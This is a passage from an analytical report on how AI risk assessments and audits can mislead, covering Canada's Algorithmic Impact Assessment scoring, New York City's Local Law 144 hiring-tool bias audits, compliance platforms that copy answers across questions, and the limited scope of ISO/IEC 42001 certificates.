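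*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with numerical ranges and probability distributions. Nobody has good numbers for many AI risks, so this could replace one kind of false precision with another. But a wide range at least shows the reader that the assessor is unsure, which a yellow cell in a matrix does not. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk-management products, argues that assessors should spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time working out how an accident could happen and whether the safeguards would stop it.

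A misleading risk matrix can do only modest harm if people use it just to set a meeting's agenda, but it can do more when a rating determines which safeguards the law or a policy requires.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Most Canadian federal institutions must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, determine which of four impact levels the system falls into.

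If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. This would lower a raw score of 58% to 49.3%, moving the system from Level III ("high impact") to Level II ("moderate impact").

| Level | Score range | Raw scores that the deduction moves down a level |
|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | none |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | 26–29% |
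| III: high impact | 51–75% | 51–58% |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | 76–88% |

The deduction therefore matters for about a third of the scores in Level III and half of those in Level IV. A department gets the full deduction with 62 of the 77 mitigation points and none with 61, so a single favourable answer can lower a system by a whole level. The department answers the mitigation questions about itself, though it should be ready to supply documents if asked.

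The rule usefully gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, but the size of the deduction doesn't depend on whether those safeguards address the system's main risks. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department that consulted nobody could still score 67 (87%) and receive the full 15% deduction.

A lower level also brings lighter duties. When Bitar, Hall and Deshaies described the rules a few years ago in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a person had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, and the department needed a contingency plan in case the system became unavailable. A department could thus report good safeguards and no longer have to keep one of the most important, the human final decision. They added that people making these decisions tend to defer to automated outputs, so this safeguard was already imperfect.

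### What the total hides

Because the risk score is a sum, low marks in one area can offset high marks in another. The questions on impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment, are worth at most 52 points, and the question on the type of decision is worth up to 8. A system that scored the maximum on both and nothing elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36%, which would put it at Level II, "moderate impact". A system with no points for impact could reach Level III on its data, project and technical set-up alone. Real systems are unlikely to be so lopsided, but Level II can still include both a fairly harmless system with messy data and a well-documented system that can ruin lives.

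Missing knowledge also lowers the score. The guide tells departments to choose the option with the fewest points when they don't know the answer to a question. This is prudent for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it is imprudent for risk questions, because a team that has never checked whether its system harms disabled people gets the same points as a team that has checked and found no harm. The Nimrod safety case, by contrast, left its unexamined hazards marked "Unclassified".

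Teams can also see how their answers affect the result. The Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays the impact level and the scores, and people can use it as often as they need. This helps a team learn what would make its system safer, but it would equally help a team find the easiest way to get a Level II rating. None of the evidence here shows that a department has used the form to find an easier rating.

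### How departments have filled it in

Use of the form began slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, an early trade-press article, cites a newspaper report that only one assessment had appeared, from the Treasury Board itself. Bitar and colleagues counted five since April 2019. They attributed the low number to the pandemic, a later start date for the systems covered, and departments that may not have known about the rules. The Treasury Board had not disciplined anyone for non-compliance.

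By August 2024 there were 22 assessments, Kaye (2024) reported in *AI Governance on the Ground* for the World Privacy Forum, a research group. Benoit Deshaies, one of the three officials behind the earlier review, told Kaye that quality had improved but still varied. IT departments had often run the early assessments, and Deshaies doubted that technical staff without a background in law or human rights were equipped to do so. Departments did better when they worked with the Treasury Board's team, which was optional.

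These impressions come from people who run the scheme, and they are not very flattering. Outsiders have also looked at individual forms. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined one for a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. It found a series of yes/no questions with no room to elaborate. The question about training data covered only its general type, and the questions on mitigation covered only whether documented processes existed. A reader could learn that the department had a process for unexpected harm, but not why the system might cause harm.

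*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares visa applicants' Reddit posts with the official assessment of a system that Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses to sort applications by risk. Applicants described long waits and uncertainty as harms in themselves, and the researchers conclude that the assessment did not adequately capture them. They also found applicants trying to work out the decision rules from one another's cases, despite the government's published documents. People who post about their visas are probably unhappier than most applicants, and the study can't show that the system's Level II rating was wrong. But a department could answer every question in the assessment honestly and still overlook the kind of harm these applicants described.

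The forms have still been useful. IRCC's assessments are the main public source of information about its automated systems, according to Kaye. Immigration lawyers learned from an analysis of effects by gender and age, attached to one assessment, that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how a system sorted applicants. They could not have worked this out from the score.

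Peer review is the main check on the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to start by comparing the answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. This comparison could catch an undeserved deduction at Level II or III.

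Peer review is required only from Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I also avoids the review that might have found the mistake. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that manages the workload of employment insurance claims lists a raw score of 30 points, Level I, and "None" for peer review. No outside expert had to confirm that rating, though it may well be right.

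### When assessors disagree

Scores can also mislead because two careful people can answer the same question differently. Cox argues that nobody can objectively choose a severity category for a harm with uncertain consequences, so different users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

Two assessors can agree on every fact about an AI system and still rate the severity of its mistakes differently. Suppose a medical chatbot's mistakes usually do the patient no harm, but about one in a thousand leads to a death. An assessor who thinks of the usual outcome enters "minor", while one who thinks of the worst enters "catastrophic". The UK's National Risk Register rates the reasonable worst case. Telling both assessors to do the same would narrow the gap, but they might then disagree about what is reasonable.

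Glen Alleman, who worked on risk in crewed spaceflight, made a similar objection in a comment on the Eight to Late post, arguing that multiplying two single numbers is a mistake because likelihood and severity each have a range of possible values. Alleman's own programme still used a five-by-five grid, but engineers defined each level in specific technical terms for each class of risk, such as propulsion. Ratings based on such definitions depend less on the assessor's temperament, but the definitions are much harder to write for harms such as lost dignity or autonomy, which the Canadian questionnaire also covers.

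Assessors can easily disagree about how to answer some of the Canadian questions. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* singles out the question of whether the stakes of the decision are "very high", which can only be answered yes or no. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar, complained to Research Money that the final score also leaves room for interpretation. The single question on the type of decision is worth up to 8 of the 169 points, so two assessors who differ only on that question could end up almost five percentage points apart, which can matter near a threshold.

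All this shows that assessors could disagree, but not how often they do. A government could find out fairly cheaply by giving the same file to several teams and comparing the levels they assign. It would have to interpret the result with care, because teams will often agree by chance if most systems fall into the same category. By December 2023, IRCC had published seven assessments, at least five of them at Level II, according to its reply to a parliamentary inquiry, *CIMM* (2023). If two teams each assigned 90% of systems to Level II and the rest to Level III at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, which in this case would leave zero.

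Even real agreement between teams wouldn't prove that a rating was right. If two teams both follow an instruction to give unknown risks the fewest points, they will agree on those risks and may both be wrong.

### One answer, many claims

Companies that must comply with several laws and standards often use compliance software that links similar questions, so that staff don't have to answer each one separately. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Amplifier Effect* how these links can amplify a mistake. They inspected the code of two EU-funded platforms for small and medium-sized companies, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, which mainly cover cybersecurity rules.

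When a user saves an answer to a question, the platform copies the answer and its evidence to every question linked to it, directly or through other questions. With four sets of rules, and an average of three linked questions in each of the other three, one decision by the user produces about ten compliance claims for the company (1 + 3 × 3). This is an upper limit, and the real number depends on how densely the company's questions are linked.

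In the paper's worked example, a user answers "yes" when asked whether the company's risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a report from a scanning program. The platform copies the answer and the report to three more questions. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers rely on the same incomplete scan.

The example has another problem, which a complete scan would not have fixed. Each question in the chain resembles the next, but the first and last differ in meaning. The last is whether the company's products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A company can have an excellent risk assessment that covers known vulnerabilities and finds several in its product. Its honest "yes" to the first question would then become a false "yes" to the last.

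Both platforms can use AI to suggest new links between questions. Each link a user accepts may join two groups, so that later answers spread further. CYBER-BRIDGE also has an AI assistant that finds similar questions, drafts answers to all of them and lets the user accept the whole batch at once. The idea also appears outside cybersecurity. In *AI Risk Atlas*, Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) present IBM tools that use language models to help people complete the compliance questionnaires companies use before they deploy an AI model. They expect this to save effort and reduce errors, and they propose automating much of the related risk work, with human sign-off "only when necessary".

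Copying one answer to every question that asks the same thing could make mistakes less likely. Suppose that ten questions really do ask the same thing and that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the company answers each question separately, there is a 65% chance of at least one mistake. If it copies one answer to all ten, the chance is only 10%, but a mistake makes all ten answers wrong. The average number of wrong answers is one in both cases. Copying also removes a warning sign. An auditor who finds nine answers of "no" and one of "yes" to the same question will ask why, whereas ten matching answers suggest that the company is well organized.

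Kekatos and colleagues scored thirteen tools on six features, including whether a person must approve each copied answer and whether the software compares answers with data from the company's systems. Large corporate suites scored best overall. CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, which the researchers call their own platforms, scored worst. The researchers attribute this to a deliberate choice to save small companies work. They recommend that users separately confirm a copied answer when it would overwrite an earlier one, or when an answer to an optional question would be used for a mandatory one.

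The comparison assesses the tools' designs, not how people use them. The researchers scored the eleven commercial products from public information without trying them, so a vendor could reasonably dispute the results. They have described how to measure behaviour, such as how quickly people give favourable answers and how many claims rest on the same document, but have not yet done it. CYBERFORT already has 109 users at 43 companies, and its database contains most of the necessary records.

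## What did New York City's mandatory bias audits show?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Employers must publish the results, so outsiders can examine them, whereas most AI audits stay private. Researchers have collected more than a hundred of the published audits, counted how many employers posted one, and interviewed the auditors. State officials have also checked how well the city enforces the law.

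### What Local Law 144 requires

Local Law 144 covers software that uses AI or statistics to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasts a year could cost up to $547,500. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job advertisement.

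Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. If two employers use identical software, one may need an audit and the other may not, depending on how each describes its hiring process. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups often asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them.

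The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it lets an employer publish figures that show large disparities and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer that complies has therefore shown only that an auditor calculated the required figures. Early news reports, however, said companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

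### How an impact ratio works

Those figures are "impact ratios". The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool puts forward, and divides it by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women.

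People usually judge these ratios by the "four-fifths rule" from 1978 US federal guidelines, which generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace civil rights laws, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The 0.8 threshold can neither prove illegal discrimination nor rule it out. The women in the example just meet the four-fifths rule, but if 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied, 1,000 fewer women than men would advance at the same rates.

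The rule also works badly for small groups. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so in an audit of 1,000 applicants they must report on a group of 20. Suppose the top group's selection rate is 50%. If the tool selects members of the group of 20 at the same rate, there is a 13% chance that seven or fewer advance, which gives a ratio below 0.8 and a false alarm. If it selects them at 0.7 times the top rate, there is a 40% chance that eight or more advance and the ratio looks acceptable. A full audit can contain 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations), so there are many chances for either error.

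Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. The auditor of such a tool replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can be badly misleading if the employer's real cut-off is much higher. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for women at that cut-off is 0.33.

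### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits on the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools for particular jobs. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. The city kept no central collection, and some employers had posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one.

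Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The audits broke results down by sex, by race, and by both together. A low ratio appeared in 23% of these breakdowns, but never in a breakdown by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants advanced at less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The other low-ratio breakdowns showed no clear pattern. The audits gave the public some evidence of racial disparities that it would probably not have had otherwise.

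The quality of the data varied widely. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used "test data", which the rules allow when there are too few real records, and the rest didn't make clear what they had used. Some of the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group, and some consisted of scores from a random-number function. If every group's scores come from the same random draw, the ratios will be close to 1 however biased the tool is, which makes the audit a clear case of what Rae and Alexander call a probatively blind check.

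Audits that use real records can mislead too, because auditors may pool data from many employers that use the same tool. Wright and colleagues understand the rules to require that each employer add some data of its own. Gerchick and colleagues point out that an audit may still contain very little or none of the employer's data, and that readers often could not tell. Suppose one employer received a tenth of the Black applicants and a tenth of the White applicants in a pool, and advanced 20% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White applicants. If the other employers advanced 50% of both groups, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.94 in the pooled data but 0.4 at that employer.

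Pooling may also explain what the researchers call "silent duplicates". JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted reports on tools from HireVue, and some of the results appear to come from the same underlying analyses. Someone who read all four reports could easily mistake one set of evidence for several that agree. DCI Consulting Group produced every audit in which the researchers found duplicates.

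Auditors didn't all calculate the ratio in the same way. They were supposed to compare each group with the most successful one, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Most of these were also DCI audits of HireVue tools, in which DCI's way of combining data sometimes made a less successful group the standard of comparison, which raises the ratios. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 45%, the third group's ratio is 0.75 compared with the first group but 0.9 compared with the second.

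Basic facts were also often missing. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't identify the date when the employer began using the tool, though the law requires it, and in 62% they couldn't identify the type of job. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the successors seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

Gerchick and one of her co-authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that has criticised these audits, but the team published its data and code, so vendors can check the counts. Most of the problems the team found didn't involve breaking the law. An employer could follow every rule and still publish an audit that revealed almost nothing about its own hiring.

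### When nobody knows an applicant's race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those with complete information. The law requires auditors to state how many people they left out for this reason, but not to work out how much including them could change the result.

Gerchick and colleagues did this themselves. Suppose that a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and that x applicants are of unknown race or sex. The group's selection rate is lowest if all x belong to it and the tool rejected them all, and highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected them all:

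s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most successful group gives a range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose that 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.9. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women falls to 45/120, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If all 20 were women whom the tool selected, the rate rises to 65/120 and the ratio to 1.08. So the true ratio could be below 0.8 even though the published one is well above it.

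When the researchers applied this method to the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. They don't regard the method's assumption as realistic, since the missing applicants will hardly ever all belong to one group. They also tried assuming that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. In the example, ten of the 20 would then be women, and even if the tool rejected all ten, the ratio would be 45/110 divided by 0.5, or 0.82. Under this milder assumption, 28% of the impact ratios in the real audits had a lower bound below 0.8.

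The calculation shows that many of the published ratios are much less certain than they look, but neither figure is an estimate of how many tools discriminate. Both are shares of ratios, not of audits or tools, and both include ratios that were already below 0.8 without the missing data. The 70% can't describe all groups at once, because it comes from assigning the same missing people to each group in turn. The 28% doesn't show that the other 72% of ratios are safe, because people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it. Auditors could narrow the ranges by reporting how the tool treated applicants of unknown race or sex, but they aren't required to.

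Despite all this, some auditors and vendors made sweeping claims. A dashboard for one tool marked every result green, for "clear", though the audit had used only test data. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. Labels like "clear" and "passed" can raise people's trust, though the law itself doesn't give tools a pass.

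### Why most employers have posted nothing

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job applicant might. The students had up to 30 minutes for each employer. After checking and follow-up emails, the researchers had found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, they found audits from 14 and notices from 12.

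The study found no posted audit for about 95% of employers, but it can't show how many of them were breaking the law. An employer with no visible audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also be unaware of the law, may have chosen to keep a completed audit secret, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it. Outsiders can't tell lawful reasons from unlawful ones, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

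The students' searches also tested whether applicants could use the information. The students clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often ran out of time. Only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered by the law. The sample consisted largely of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, and the searches took place only a few months after the law took effect, so compliance may have been different at other employers or later.

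Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they found (2.3%) were below 0.8, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. These results are roughly compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios are low, and an audit has 23 that vary independently, 42% of audits will have at least one low ratio. The comparison is only approximate, since real ratios aren't independent and Gerchick and colleagues had a larger and later sample.

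Wright and colleagues suspect that employers are more likely to publish favourable audits. In a related interview study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Another employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though nobody outside the company knows why. Employers have a motive to hide bad results because a low ratio could help someone who sues them for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fine.

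If employers hide bad audits, the published ones make hiring software look fairer than it is. Suppose half of all audits contain a low ratio, and employers publish every good audit but only one in five of the bad ones. Only 17% of published audits would then contain a low ratio. The 53% in the later collection shows that many employers, or their vendors, publish unflattering figures, but it doesn't show how many bad audits went unpublished.

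### What the auditors found difficult

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists who worked with the law. Most liked its aims, and most thought it didn't work very well. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the better ones.

Auditors had great difficulty getting data. The law places its duties on employers, but employers usually rent their software from a vendor, which may hold the data the auditor needs. Some vendors resisted sharing it, and non-disclosure agreements also made it harder to get. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and had to be "aggressive" to get the data.

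Auditors also had a lot of freedom to choose which data to use. The same interviewee said that an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". They added that nobody on the team would do this, but a reader of the audit report would have trouble spotting it.

The rules forbid auditors from guessing an applicant's race or sex, but interviewees said it still happened, often based on names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because about half of the US population is female. That assumption can't reveal a difference between men and women because it contains no information about which applicants the tool selected.

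The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only calculated the ratios, some also advised clients on how to improve them, and others prepared companies for an audit and rejected the title of auditor. A few early audits were done by a different department of the same employer, which calls their independence into question.

The interviewees weren't a representative sample, as 42 people received invitations and some known auditors declined. Most participants sell services connected with the law, so they might favour stricter requirements. But they have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own trade, so their accounts of guessing and selective data are fairly credible. They also reported some benefits. Several clients began to document their AI systems, and one auditor said clients who had denied that their tools could be biased came to accept it.

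### What happened when the state checked the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcement. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

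The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, though one company may account for several. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

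The names of these 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. All 32 had published an audit, so they were probably among the more diligent employers, and the comparison is weak evidence about the much larger number that posted nothing.

For those employers, the department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants who never learn that a tool has scored them don't know to complain. Complaining could also be difficult. State auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

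The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it also said that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints, so the lack of evidence was not very reassuring. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, more technical advice and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main findings.

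Enforcement may be changing. The department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine set out an AI strategy in October 2026 that emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Extra staff could find more mistakes in published audits, but the department would find missing audits only if it started doing what it declined to do in its reply to the Comptroller.

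### How to write a better law

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws of this kind.

| Recommendation | Problem in New York |
|---|---|
| Put all audits in a public central collection and at a standard web address | Audits are scattered across company websites |
| Keep old audits available | New audits sometimes replace old ones |
| Use a standard, machine-readable format with dates and version numbers | Readers often can't tell which version an audit covers |
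| Cover more groups | Audits leave out age, disability and pregnancy |
| Give auditors more access to the system | Auditors struggle to get data |
| Analyse applicants with missing information and report ranges | Ratios ignore these applicants |
| Explain how data were pooled and test realistic cut-offs | Pooled data and median scores can hide disparities |
| Set guidelines for an auditor's overall verdict | Auditors and vendors make up their own |
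| Name the people responsible and explain how the company uses the results | Readers can't see whether anyone acts on an audit |
| Require action, enforce the law, and make employers register an audit before using a tool | A bad result has no automatic consequence |

The first three would be fairly cheap and would have saved the researchers much of their searching, but they would not reduce an employer's incentive to claim an exemption. To address this, Wright and colleagues would base the law's scope on what a tool does, covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claimed to give it. Together with compulsory registration, this would make a missing audit much stronger evidence of a violation, although officials would still have to find out which employers use such tools.

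Groves and colleagues also recommend placing duties on vendors, who know the systems best. New York City left vendors out of its law partly because many are based outside its jurisdiction, so covering them may require a state or national law. The researchers also want clearer definitions, professional standards for auditors, and legal protection for auditors who collect data.

A pass mark is harder to get right. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one, because under the present law it can be safer for a company to withhold bad results than to fix the tool. A minimum would give "pass" a real meaning, but some fair tools would fail because of chance results in small groups, and companies would have a stronger reason to choose flattering data. It would probably work best alongside rules on sampling and missing data. Lawmakers could also give employers that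 publish honestly some protection from lawsuits. That would weaken the motive for secrecy but might leave rejected applicants with less chance of compensation.

Even a perfect audit of the software would not cover the human recruiters an employer might use instead. An applicant who sees that the software has an impact ratio of 0.7 might prefer a human recruiter, but the recruiter's ratio could be 0.6, and no law requires the employer to publish it. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers report on both the software and their human recruiters.

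## How can a sound assessment be applied to the wrong thing?

Many of New York's audits rested on poor data or calculations. But even when an assessor measures well and reports the result accurately, people can rely on it for something the assessor never examined. They may treat a check of a company's procedures as a check of its product, or a test of last month's model as a test of today's. Rechecking the assessor's work won't reveal this mistake, because the work may contain no errors. Readers have to compare what the assessor examined with what they plan to rely on.

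### A certificate for procedures

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, according to an article from the think tank CEPA. The standard, published in December 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Together these arrangements make up an "AI management system", which ISO/IEC (2025) define as the parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives for AI, and the processes for achieving them.

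The certificate therefore describes the company. As CEPA's article points out, it doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias. Similarly, a hospital can have an excellent procedure for investigating infections and still have a lot of infections.

A certificate may cover only a small part of a company. According to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, the certified "organisation" can be a single department. A new company may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that its policies and procedures exist. Manimbo and Sigman (2026) explain in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that certification has an explicit scope, which names the AI systems it covers. Buyers can therefore check whether the scope includes the product they want, but they have to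 look beyond the company's announcement that it is certified.

### Who issues it, and under what rules

Private firms, not ISO, audit and certify organizations, and accreditation bodies check those firms. Schellman, which employs Manimbo and Sigman, certified Anthropic in January 2025 under accreditation from a US body, the ANSI National Accreditation Board. A year later, the UK's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution (BSI) as its first certifier for the standard.

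A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for the certifiers since July 2025. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) states that certifiers must now follow the standard to offer accredited certification. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of the rules in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

The audit has two stages. Auditors first study the management system's design on paper, then check whether the company follows its own policies and procedures. They return for a smaller audit in each of the next two years, and the company needs a new full audit in the third.

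The certifier is not allowed to advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or to carry out their internal audits, even under another name. Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. Until 2027, lead auditors may substitute three information-security audits for the three AI audits they would otherwise need. These qualifications are reasonable for examining how an organisation works, but they wouldn't equip someone to find out whether a model can help build a weapon.

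Before the audit, the company must state whether it will withhold any relevant information, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without the information, and if it can't, the audit may not go ahead. A company can therefore keep its source code private and still get a certificate.

The rules are meant to keep people from mistaking the certificate for an assessment of a product. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The company may not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one. The audit is also not a legal compliance audit, according to a note.

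Companies can follow these rules and still imply that a certificate covers more than it does. Salesforce announced a certificate for three of its AI products and wrote that independent auditors had "validated that Salesforce's AI is built and run with transparency and responsibility". It added that the certificate reaffirmed its commitment to managing AI in compliance with the law. BSI, which sells the certification, says the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation. Salesforce never wrote that anyone had certified its products as safe, and "built and run" can refer to procedures, but a hurried buyer could easily read the announcement as a claim about safety. Anthropic (2025) stayed closer to the standard when it described its certificate as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks.

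### What supporters say it is good for

Supporters of the standard mostly make modest claims. BSI argues that oversight of AI is often split between departments with nobody in charge, and that the standard gives people defined roles and leaves a record of who decided what. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that rigid laws struggle to keep pace with AI, while standards had given Synthesia a structure for managing risk, security and privacy. Corporate customers also get evidence that an outsider has looked at how a supplier manages AI, which most of them couldn't check themselves.

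Manimbo and Sigman treat the certificate as a foundation and recommend adding technical checks. One option is AIUC-1, a framework for AI agents that combines governance rules with technical tests. ISO/IEC 42006 also allows a certificate to be used in a separate product certification scheme, which has its own rules about marks.

Most of these supporters sell certificates or hold one, but their claims are plausible. A company that has put someone in charge of AI risks and keeps a list of those risks will probably deal with more of them than a company that hasn't. But nobody quoted here compares how often AI systems fail at certified and uncertified companies, so we can only guess how large the benefit is.

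The size matters because Manimbo and Sigman also say that companies that treat governance as a sign of trustworthiness win customers faster. If an audit filters out no unsafe products but increases their use, it does net harm unless preparing for it makes the products safer. The case for ISO/IEC 42001 depends heavily on preparation having that effect.

Companies could also wrongly use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026, European standards bodies published a separate standard to help providers of high-risk systems comply with the Act. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to meet the relevant requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with the European standard but can't replace it.

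### Testing a part and judging the whole

An auditor can be right about a part and still draw a wrong conclusion about the whole. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this "abstraction error" can happen at a frontier AI company:

- The auditor examines the best-known system and misses riskier ones, such as research models, versions adapted for one customer, or internal tools with more permissions than the public product.
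- The auditor tests a set-up that differs from the one in use, perhaps because the company has since relaxed a filter or changed the model's standing instructions.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe when someone combines them.
- The company protects its public service well but its training computers badly. A thief who copies the model can then run it without the safeguards that the auditor approved.

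Suppose a test finds that an AI agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of steps, and a customer gives it tasks of 20 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the agent will make at least one harmful mistake in 18% of tasks. The 1% figure is correct for a single step, but a customer who takes it as the risk per task will underestimate that risk 18-fold.

Abstraction errors can also cause false alarms. A model that shows worrying abilities when tested alone may be fairly safe behind strong controls, so a ban based only on that test could block a useful product.

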